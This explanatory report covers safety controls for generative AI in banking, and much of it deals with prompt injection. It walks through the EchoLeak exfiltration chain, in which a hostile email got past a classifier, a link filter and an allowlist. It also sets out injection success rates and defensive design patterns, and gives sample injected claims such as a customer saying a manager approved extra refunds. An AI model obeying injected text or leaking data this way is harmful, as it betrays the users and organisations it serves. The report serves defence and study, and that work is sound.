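# Safety controls specific to generative AI: free-form input, free-form output and autonomous action

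## What can a generative system do that a classical model cannot, and which controls does that call for?

A safety control is a measure that keeps an AI system from causing harm or limits the harm when something goes wrong, such as a test before launch, a filter on what the system writes or a cap on the money it can move. Organisations developed most of their safety practices on classical models, which are machine-learning or statistical models that turn structured inputs into a number, a class or a ranking. A credit score is the standard example. A generative system, such as ChatGPT or the chat assistant in a bank's app, is a product that combines a model that writes open-ended content with instructions, data sources and tools. People address it in ordinary language, it writes text that nobody listed in advance, and in many products it now operates other software. Some of the older controls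 apply to it almost unchanged. Others work less well, and some controls had no use before generative systems existed.

Banking is a convenient place to study the difference because bank supervisors have published guidance on how to check classical models and, in 2026, said where they think that guidance stops applying.

### How banks check a classical model

On 17 April 2026 the US Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the guidance on models that banks had followed since 2011. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2, defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories "to process input data into quantitative estimates". The definition excludes spreadsheet arithmetic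 and software that merely follows fixed rules. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that it is narrower than the 2011 definition.

Validation under SR 26-2 has three components. Reviewers assess conceptual soundness by examining the model's design, including its assumptions, the choice of data and the tests that the developers ran. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected as customers, products and markets change, and a model that no longer does may need to be adjusted or rebuilt. The agencies also want "effective challenge", which means critical review by experts who are independent enough to object and senior enough to get something changed. The guidance is not binding, and the agencies state that departing from it will not in itself draw criticism. They expect it to be relevant mostly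 to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

In a footnote, the agencies excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions over several steps) from the guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other machine learning. For any tool it leaves out, the agencies ask each bank to let its own risk management and governance practices guide its choice of controls. A bank with a chat assistant therefore still has to decide how to control it, but the guidance gives it no list of checks to start from. In a companion bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC repeated the exclusion and announced an upcoming request for information on banks' use of AI. In November it issued a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026).

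The agencies cited novelty and speed as their reasons and did not argue that the three checks would fail on a generative system. Whether the checks would fail depends on how such a system works.

### How a language-model product works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again for the next token. Breeden (2025), in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, attributes much of the difference between language models and older machine learning to this procedure. Developers optimised each older algorithm for one problem, whereas they train a language model to predict the next token across the broadest possible range of contexts.

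A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. At temperature T, the software raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the model assigns 0.7 to "charged", 0.2 to "refunded" and 0.1 to "waived" after the words "The fee on your account was". At T = 1, these probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, they become roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and as T approaches zero, the software picks "charged" practically every time. A low temperature makes answers more repeatable but not more accurate, because if the most likely word is wrong, the customer keeps getting the same error.

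The context is everything the model reads before it answers. It begins with the system prompt, which contains the deploying organisation's standing instructions, followed by the user's messages, and it may also include documents. In retrieval, software searches a chosen collection and copies the relevant passages into the context, so that the model can answer a question about fees from this month's fee schedule rather than from its training data. Builders mark off these parts, but the model still receives them as one sequence of tokens.

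A model on its own only writes text. It acts on the world through tool calls, which are structured requests that the model writes and other software carries out. In an agent, this happens in a loop. The model writes a tool call, the software executes it and adds the result to the context, and the model uses the longer context to write the next call, until it writes a final answer. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assistants from agents by how much of the task they complete. An assistant mainly recommends or drafts, while an agent performs a sequence of actions towards an objective. The paper favours designs in which the model interprets the request and selects the tools, and specialised software does the arithmetic.

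### A bank's assistant beside a credit score

Suppose a bank puts an assistant in its app that reads customers' messages and account records, answers questions about fees, and can refund those fees. Because it can issue refunds, it is an agent, whatever the app calls it. A customer asks why the bank took $35 on Tuesday when her pay was about to arrive. The system prompt instructs the assistant to discuss only fees and to refund at most one overdraft fee per customer per year. Software retrieves the overdraft page of the fee schedule. The model writes a tool call for the week's transactions, and the result shows the $35 fee and, a day later, the wages. A second call finds no earlier refund this year. A third requests a $35 refund. The bank's payment software credits the account and returns a confirmation, and the model writes the customer a two-sentence explanation.

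The same bank has a credit-scoring model. It takes perhaps twenty fields from an application, such as income, existing debt and missed payments, and returns the probability that the applicant will default within two years.

Conceptual soundness is easy to check in the score. A reviewer can go through the fields, ask why each is there, and check that the predicted risk rises with missed payments as it should. In *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025), all at Wells Fargo, applied the same checks to generative systems and found problems with conceptual soundness. Banks mostly build on models from outside vendors, who disclose little about how they made them, and the training data are so vast that testing their integrity is "virtually impossible". Vendor secrecy is an old problem, and under SR 26-2, which has a section on it,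 the principles still apply. A bank can also review whatever it added itself, such as the system prompt, the documents and the list of tools. But it cannot infer the assistant's behaviour from its design, as a reviewer can infer a score from a scorecard. Asking the model for its reasons does not help much either because, as Breeden points out, the explanation is another generated answer and no easier to trace than the first.

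Outcomes analysis is affected more. If the bank lends to 10,000 people whom the model gave a 4% chance of default, about 400 should default. If 700 do, the bank knows that the model is wrong and by how much. But no later event shows whether the assistant explained the overdraft fee well, so somebody has to judge whether the answer is correct, complete, relevant and civil. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that this takes either carefully designed metrics or expensive human annotation, and that random sampling can prevent a tester from reproducing an output exactly. According to *Responsible Innovation* (2025), a paper on language models in finance, standard accuracy measures such as precision and recall often miss hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs.

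This difficulty applies to the assistant's prose, which has no outcome to check it against, but not to everything the assistant does. Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish bounded output, such as a classification, from newly generated text. If the bank uses the same language model only to sort messages into "fee question", "lost card" and "complaint", staff can label a thousand messages and count the model's errors, as they would for any classifier. An auditor can also compare each refund with the bank's refund policy.

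To monitor a score, analysts compare this month's applicants with the people in the development data. One common measure, the population stability index, sums (a − e) × ln(a/e) over the score bands, where a is a band's share of applicants now and e is its share at development. A band that has grown from 10% to 20% of applicants contributes 0.07. Customers' messages do not come in bands, and the assistant's behaviour can change while its customers stay the same, because the vendor ships a new version or a colleague rewrites a line of the system prompt. Breeden concludes that validation on a given date is necessary but insufficient, and that monitoring must become the main control. Part of his argument goes too far, because he describes systems that keep learning from new data, whereas a deployed language model's parameters ordinarily stay fixed until somebody retrains or replaces it. The conclusion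 can instead be supported by the more modest point that the context differs in every conversation.

All three difficulties arise from the range of possible inputs. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) concludes that exhaustive validation is infeasible because people can express one task in many forms. It still finds value in testing before launch and also recommends controls at run time. The number of possible inputs is only part of the problem. A classical model with twenty fields of ten bands each also has too many combinations (10²⁰) to test exhaustively, but the values in each field have a known range and order, so a tester who has tried debts of $10,000 and $20,000 can usually make a decent guess about $15,000. Two sentences have no comparable midpoint, and adding a single "not" can reverse a request.

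### Where the new controls come from

A loan applicant who overstates his income can change his score, but not the formula that the developers fitted to calculate it. The bank's assistant receives both its rules and its customers' messages as text, so a customer's message can act as an instruction. For example, a customer might claim that a branch manager has already approved three refunds, or that the one-a-year limit ended last week. A stranger's payment reference in the account records can have the same effect, an attack known as prompt injection. Free-form input, the first source of new controls, calls for screens (rules or classifiers that inspect incoming text), designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions, and hostile testing by people who try to talk the system out of its rules.

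Free-form output is another source of risk. A credit score can be too high or too low, but a generated answer about fees can cite a fee that does not exist, promise a refund that the bank never agreed to, or repeat another customer's transactions. An answer can also be accurate but offensive, which is why Bhattacharyya and colleagues test for hallucination and toxicity separately. Organisations address these failures by checking grounding, which is how well a named source supports each claim in an answer, and by screening outgoing text. Some also mark generated content so that people can recognise it later.

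Then there is action. A bank can correct a wrong sentence about a fee with another sentence, but it has to recover a refund that went to the wrong account. The controls in this group restrict what the system can reach or do:

- Least privilege gives the system only the access that its present task requires.
- A policy engine, which is software outside the model, allows, refuses or escalates each proposed action by fixed rules.
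- A sandbox isolates an agent from files, networks and systems that it has no business with.
- Human approval makes a named kind of action wait until a person permits it.

US regulators have begun asking banks what limits they place on their AI agents, how they monitor and approve what the agents do, and how they can shut them down, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a Reuters report that relies on unnamed sources.

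Autonomous action is the least novel of the three capabilities, because classical models act too. Lenders wire credit scores straight into approval systems, and trading algorithms have placed orders for decades. But in the lending system, a programmer wrote the rule "approve above 680", so a score can lead only to approval or refusal. A generative assistant selects the tool, fills in the amount and the account, and decides what to do next, partly based on text that a customer typed. An agent's ability to act calls for new controls mostly because language steers its actions.

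### A test for controls with no analogue

Lists of controls for generative AI tend to mix new controls with ones already used for classical models. Asking whether a control would be useful for a credit-scoring model separates the two fairly well. Six examples illustrate this test.

| Control | Its job at a credit score | Analogue? |
|---|---|---|
| Drift monitoring | Compare current applicants and defaults with the development data | Yes |
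| Fairness testing | Compare scores and approvals across groups of applicants | Yes |
| Screen for instructions in incoming text | None: no field can carry an instruction | No |
| Grounding check | None: the score contains no claims for a source to support | No |
| Policy engine over tool calls | None: the score requests no action | No |
| Human approval | Let an underwriter review borderline applications | In part |

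Drift monitoring and fairness testing both have analogues in classical models, but the assistant still needs them. The "no analogue" test measures a control's novelty, not its importance. A bank that neglected drift monitoring because it is old-fashioned could fail to notice when a vendor's update changed how its assistant describes overdrafts.

Human approval is harder to classify as specific to generative AI, because underwriters already review model recommendations. But an underwriter sees a finished recommendation of a familiar kind, with the file at hand. An employee who approves the assistant's refund permits one step in the middle of a task, and the assistant chose that step and assembled the evidence for it. The policy engine has only a little in common with the lender's cut-off. Both apply fixed rules before a model's output takes effect, but the cut-off converts a number into a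 decision, while the policy engine has to evaluate a request that the model composed, including the amount and the recipient.

Some controls with no analogue in classical models are long established in other fields. Operating system designers worked out least privilege, a computer security principle, in the 1970s. Web programmers have long prevented text typed into a form from running as a database command. Forums and email providers screened messages well before models wrote any. Brokers cap the size of automated orders and keep a switch that halts a runaway algorithm, and tellers have refund limits. Breeden makes a similar comparison for agents that transact without permission, since banks already have to verify a person's authority for a transaction.

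Such precedents spare developers much new design work, but they apply only in part. The database problem had a clean solution because database languages have a strict grammar, which lets software separate commands from data. English has no such grammar, so the assistant's builders can pursue the same separation but can't use the same method to achieve it.

### Do the existing frameworks suffice?

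The best-known case for keeping the old frameworks is *Generative AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions* (2024), which Google Cloud wrote with the Alliance for Innovative Regulation, a non-profit group. It argues that model risk frameworks rest on principles, so firms can adapt them to generative AI without an entirely new regulatory structure. It also argues that risk depends on the use, and that generative AI should not by itself make an application high-risk. Validation and monitoring remain relevant, with additions such as grounding, evaluation by outcomes, red teaming (deliberate attack by testers) and human review. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, makes a similar argument about supervisors in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), maintaining that examiners already have some tools they can use.

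Google sells generative models to banks, so it has a clear interest in familiar rules. The two organisations have also changed their position. Their earlier joint paper, Google Cloud's *Applying model risk management guidance to artificial intelligence/machine learning-based risk models* (2023), excluded generative AI from its scope. Even the later paper asks regulators to clarify what documentation they expect, take grounding into account, and recognise a set of suitable controls, which are large matters to leave open in a supposedly adequate framework.

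Breeden makes the clearest opposing case, though he too has a commercial interest, as the head of an analytics firm. He accepts the principles but holds that their application "must be deeply rethought". He also writes that banks need no complete overhaul, so his disagreement with Google is narrower than it first appears and concerns methods. Google and its co-author recommend human oversight of the system's outputs. Breeden calls reliance on it a fallacy, because people who watch for rare errors stop noticing them. He would have a second language model compare sampled messages with a list of assertions written by staff, and pass the doubtful ones to a person. He also wants a fallback ready to take over, so that a bank can switch off a failing assistant. Bhattacharyya and colleagues take a position between the two. They keep the familiar components of validation and add tests for leaked personal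 data, for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its restrictions) and for false or toxic text.

No one in this exchange offers a trial comparing the two approaches, so we can only judge the arguments. The answer depends largely on what "suffice" means. The old frameworks seem good enough for deciding who owns a system, who may challenge it and what they must write down. A principle as broad as "appropriate controls" can also cover any new technique, which makes the claim that the old frameworks suffice easy to defend but not very informative. A bank that carefully applied conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring to its assistant would learn a lot about the quality of the assistant's answers, but it would still have no control to stop a persuasive message from getting the assistant to use the refund tool.

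The April 2026 guidance further complicates Google's case because it replaced the 2011 text that the case relied on and left out generative AI. In practice, supervisors do not seem to have sharply separated generative AI from other models. According to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a June 2026 Reuters report that also relies on unnamed sources, the agencies were assessing banks' AI through existing frameworks, including model risk management, rather than writing new rules.

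## How can text that a system merely reads take control of it?

Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers found a complete fix for it. Suppose a bank's website looks up a customer's fees by name in a database that takes commands in the language SQL. If the programmer pastes whatever the visitor types into the command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change what the command does. This attack is called SQL injection, and the fix is the parameterised query. The website first sends the command with a blank where the name belongs, and the database determines which operation to perform before the name is filled in. If a visitor types a command there, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name.

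A language model has no such blank. The probability of each next token depends on all the tokens before it, p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), and for the bank's assistant those include whatever a stranger wrote in a payment reference. The markers that developers put between parts of the context are also tokens. Training makes the model treat the parts differently, but its architecture does not enforce the separation.

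The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by its technical director David C, in December 2025. He argues that the similarity between the two attacks is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect that prompt injection can be fixed as completely as SQL injection. He prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks an organisation can only make attacks on a language model rarer and less harmful. If it cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, the task may not suit a language model.

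He argues from how the models work and gives no attack rates. He also overstates his case a little when he writes that a model makes no distinction between data and instructions. Models do respond differently to the same sentence in a system prompt and in an email, or attacks would succeed far more often than they do. But nothing guarantees that a model won't follow an instruction it reads in an email.

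Even a new kind of model would also have to handle cases where people want outside text to influence what the system does, which is often. If a customer asks for a summary of a letter, the summary has to include the letter's requests. If a programmer tells a coding agent to follow the setup steps in a document, the agent should carry them out. By contrast, a database never needs a customer's name to determine which operation it runs, so programmers lost nothing by preventing that.

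### Direct injection, indirect injection and adversarial examples

In direct injection, the user writes the hostile text. The customer who tells the bank's assistant that a manager has approved three refunds is trying to get around the bank's rules, but he is using his own account, so the bank knows who he is.

In indirect injection, an attacker puts instructions in an email, a web page, a document or anything else that a tool might return, and waits for somebody else's assistant to read them. The victim is usually the user, who asked for something harmless. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls this agent hijacking. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that the attack scales well, because an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a target. It makes this point in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a system card is a developer's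 published account of how it tested a model).

Developers appear to have had more success against direct attacks than indirect ones. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Sol model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on its ranking of instructions but 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The indirect figure matters more for an agent that constantly reads text written by strangers. The two tests may differ in difficulty, so the gap is only a rough guide.

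Classical models have a similar weakness to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong. For an image x and a classifier f, the attacker looks for a change δ that moves no pixel by more than a small amount ε, such that f(x + δ) differs from f(x). For example, people still see a stop sign, but the classifier labels it "speed limit". This can be dangerous in a car, but the attacker has only swapped one label for another on the developers' list, and the car then does what they programmed it to do for that label. An injected instruction can give an assistant a new task, so the possible damage extends to everything the assistant's tools can do. Someone with no knowledge of the model's mathematics can also write such an instruction in plain English.

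When a classifier screens the text a language model reads, an attacker has to combine the two attacks by finding wording that the classifier labels harmless but the model still follows.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found such wording for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. They named the flaw EchoLeak. It is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the path the data took.

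Copilot could read an employee's emails and any file the employee could open. When the employee asked a question, retrieval could place a stranger's email in the same context as confidential internal documents. Copilot could not send email by itself and could only write an answer on the employee's screen. But the software that displayed the answer also loaded any images in it, which meant sending requests to web servers. Such requests can carry information, so Copilot had a way to send data out that nobody had thought of as a tool.

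The attack began with an email to the employee. It had no effect until the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question and Copilot retrieved the email. Instructions in the email then led Copilot to gather sensitive material from the context and include it in the answer, formatted so that the display software sent it to the attacker's server. Security researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything.

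Microsoft had three checks along this route. A classifier inspected incoming text for injection attempts, but the email read like a routine business request to a human colleague and got through. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed some ways of writing them. The display software loaded content only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that would fetch pages from other sites, and the request went out through it.

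Aim Security reported the flaw privately. Microsoft made initial repairs by April and fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw was made public on 11 June, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and Microsoft has reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context. The first change blocks one way for data to leave. Only the second addresses the underlying problem, and it makes Copilot somewhat less useful because outside emails often contain what the employee wants to know.

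By Reddy and Gujral's timeline, only researchers ever ran EchoLeak. SiliconANGLE (2025) says more cautiously that it could have allowed attackers to take data, which is closer to the facts than Reddy and Gujral's claim that it was the first known case of an injection "being weaponized" to take data from a production system. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes it as an extended variant of thefts that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products. He calls the common pattern the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Designers can break the pattern by removing any one of these, for example by keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that plans its actions.

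### Ranking, marking and classifying

Other defences try to make the model less likely to follow hostile text, without changing the system's design. One is to train the model to rank sources of instructions, with the system prompt first and the user second. Retrieved documents and tool results have no authority. Developers build training conversations in which a lower source contradicts a higher one, and reward answers that follow the higher one. They also need conversations in which the lower source asks for something legitimate, or the model would learn to ignore legitimate requests from users. A bank's assistant trained this way should treat a payment reference as information about the payment, even if it contains an instruction.

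This kind of training needs a supply of attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company built to provide them. OpenAI trained it through self-play, in which attacking and defending models improve against each other, because human testers could not keep up and the company's latest models had already reached the ceiling of the usual robustness tests. However, Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may repeat the same attack many times.

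Builders can also mark untrusted text. The application wraps an email in labels, or alters its appearance throughout, and the system prompt tells the model to treat marked text as information only. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists it among the company's layered defences. David C reports that Microsoft found such marking makes injection harder and that even simple tags help. Reddy and Gujral think a hard separation between trusted and untrusted content could have stopped EchoLeak, and they suggest tags as one way to achieve it, but tags don't provide a hard separation because the model reads the label and the attack in the same sequence. The label works only to the extent that the model has been trained to respect it.

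An injection classifier is a separate model that reads incoming text and estimates how likely it is to contain an instruction aimed at the assistant. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, software blocks or flags the text. Microsoft's classifier is called Prompt Shields. Anthropic uses what it calls probes to inspect each tool result before the model acts on it. David C warns against the crudest version, a list of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. A trained classifier handles rewording better, but EchoLeak got past one. The threshold is also hard to set because business email consists largely of legitimate requests, which can resemble injected instructions.

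### How often do injections succeed?

The security firm Gray Swan ran a three-week public competition with several AI developers and with government institutes in the US and the UK (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts at indirect injection against 13 models in 41 scenarios, which included email assistants, shopping bots and coding agents. An attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also concealed it from the user. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

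Gray Swan then turned the attacks that worked on several models into a benchmark. In the September card, Anthropic reports testing Fable 5.1 on 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, without its special protections against injection. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and the chance of at least one success was 0.7% within ten attempts and 1.0% within fifteen. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, the chance within fifteen attempts was 9.2%, and for most of the others it was between 24% and 53%.

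These percentages depend on the test as well as on the model. In Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5, the rate within fifteen attempts was 2.0%. In September, the same model's rate was 4.8%, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and begun testing with some of its other safety classifiers switched on.

Newer models have since appeared, and in December Gray Swan launched a public tracker, which it says it funds itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the lowest success rates within fifteen attacks were 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. The highest was 94.3%, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run). Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7%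 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. An organisation that hosts such a model itself therefore has a much more exposed system before it adds its own defences.

Attackers can try more than once, so even a low success rate per attempt can give them a high chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 0.5%, this is about 5% after ten attempts, 39% after 100 and 63% after 200.

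Real success rates tend to climb more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan test, in which especially strong attacks had success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The gap is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so further attempts add less once the easy ones have succeeded. This slower climb applies to attackers who work through a stock of prepared attacks, while an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

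For that reason Anthropic also tests with Shade, a Gray Swan program that refines its attacks through search and training. The table shows the September results for Fable 5.1. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Without injection defences | With injection defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older Shade attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
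| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer screen, Shade | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browsing, attacks first found on an older model | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

In the first three rows the defence is the probes alone. In the browsing row it is "auto mode", which adds a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls.

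The screen-control row shows progress since February, when, according to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in that setting worked 17.8% of the time and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The coding rows are less reassuring. In July, Anthropic reported that Shade succeeded in 0.56% of its attempts on Opus 5 in coding tasks. In September, Gray Swan's stronger attacker, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%. Published defences have generally done much worse against attackers who adapt to them than against fixed lists of known attacks.

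Fable 5.1's poor coding figures arise because an older model answers whenever one of Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous cyber or biology content blocks a request. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to the older Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was on an answer from that model. None succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, because the classifier may have diverted the most aggressive requests away from it. Either way, a control meant for dangerous content had made the product more vulnerable to these attacks, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

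### Do layers help?

Anthropic responds to the high figures by calling the Shade tests deliberately permissive, because the attacker practises on the same scenarios used in the test and gets 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually does not know how the target is set up, and repeated failures may reveal the attack. Anthropic also relies on layered defences. The probes inspect input, and in auto mode another classifier inspects outgoing actions, so an attack has to defeat both.

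If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get through both. How closely real layers fit this assumption has to be measured. EchoLeak passed three checks in a row because its designers dealt with each in turn. The browsing result, no successes in 1,100 attempts, is encouraging but inconclusive, because the attacks came from earlier tests on Claude Opus 4.7 and nobody had tuned them to defeat auto mode.

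The claim that layers make the attacker work harder has better support. Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes increased the average number of attempts per success from about two to about eight, and against the older one from about eleven to nearly fifty. That is a serious obstacle for a thief who must attack one company's assistant without being noticed, particularly if the company follows David C's advice to log tool calls and investigate any that fail. It helps less against an attacker who sends the same email to thousands of inboxes, since he needs only a few to work and extra attempts take him almost no effort.

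The developers do not claim to have solved prompt injection. Even The Decoder's article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

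## How can an agent be designed so that a successful injection does little harm?

Training, marking and classifiers all let some injections through. A cautious designer therefore assumes that the model will sometimes obey hostile text, and limits what that text can influence. Microsoft's rule of thumb is that an attacker with an injection can make an agent do anything it could do at a user's request, and that the model can also do any of those things by mistake. A bank that follows this rule lists everything its assistant can reach and works out what a stranger could do with that access.

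### The Rule of Two

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. An agent that reads hostile web pages but holds no private data has nothing to leak. Outsiders cannot mislead an agent that reads only what its owner writes, even if it holds private data and can send email. An agent that holds private data and reads hostile text cannot leak the data if it has no way to send anything out.

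Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this observation into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

Property C is broader than the trifecta's third element because it also covers actions that do damage without sending data out, such as issuing a refund. A new session starts with an empty context, but an agent that needs all three properties in one session also needs supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

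Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant. A spam message could contain instructions to forward the user's inbox. The developer can remove A by letting the agent read only mail from trusted senders, or B by running it in a test environment without real data. The developer can restrict C by letting the agent write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft. An agent's combination of A, B and C can also change during a session. For example, it could browse the web first and gain access to internal systems only after the software has cut off its outside communication.

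The bank's assistant has all three properties, since it reads payment references written by strangers, sees account records and issues refunds. The bank could hide the references from the model, but then the assistant couldn't tell a customer what a payment was for. If the model can see the references, an employee would have to approve the refunds.

The rule is quick to apply but coarse, because it depends on how many of the properties an agent has and ignores which data affects which action. It also allows some harm, since an agent with A and C but no private data can still send spam, a risk that Meta says the rule does not cover. Meta also admits that some sought-after uses, such as background work with nobody available to approve actions, will be hard to fit into the rule.

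### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can reliably meet this requirement, so they describe six patterns for agents with deliberately limited abilities.

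| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it arrives in a tool result | Tasks where the model must read what it fetched |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside data | Change what goes into a planned call | Tasks where a document determines the next step |
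| Map-reduce | Separate models without tools each read one document and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document | Free comparison of several documents |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Falsify a value that the planner passes on unseen | Plans that require the planner to understand the text |
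| Code-then-execute | The model writes a whole program, which then calls the tools and reading models | Falsify values in the program | Tasks whose steps nobody can set out in advance |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query, but not the wording of the reply | Replies that depend on the user's exact words |

Suppose a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to her boss. Under plan-then-execute, the agent commits in advance to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss. A hostile calendar entry can change the email's text, but not its recipient, and it cannot add another tool call.

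Context minimisation is a defence against hostile users. If a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount, the model first turns his request into a database search for current offers. Software then deletes his message, so it is no longer in the context when the model writes the quote.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is the best-known example of code-then-execute. Debenedetti and others published this Google DeepMind work in 2025. CaMeL combines a planning model and a reading model with labels that record where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts work together. Suppose a user writes, "Send the report to the address in Bob's email."

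1. The planning model reads the request, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch Bob's email, extract the address, fetch the report, send the report to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it with two labels, one for its source and one for the people allowed to read it.
3. The reading model receives the email and returns an address. It has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address. The interpreter stores the address and records that it came from the email.
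4. The interpreter fetches the report, whose label lists the user and her team as permitted readers.
5. Before the interpreter sends anything, it runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, the values and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger. The reading model may follow the instruction, but it cannot send anything, and the program has no line that forwards an inbox. The attacker can still make the reading model return the attacker's address instead of the one Bob meant. The planned call then goes ahead with the wrong address unless the policy blocks it.

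A policy that allows the report to go only to people who may already read it keeps it from the stranger. A policy that requires the user to have typed the recipient's address herself also blocks Bob's correct address, so her legitimate request fails. A policy that accepts any address from the reading model would let the report go to the stranger. An organisation can have the software ask the user to confirm the address, though this interrupts her.

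*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) estimates how much protection planning in advance gives without labels. It examines 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack requires a tool or file that the program for the user's task would never use, so the attack would normally fail whatever the reading model did. In the other 47, the planned steps could be enough to carry out the attack, so any protection has to come from labels and policies.

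### How labels spread

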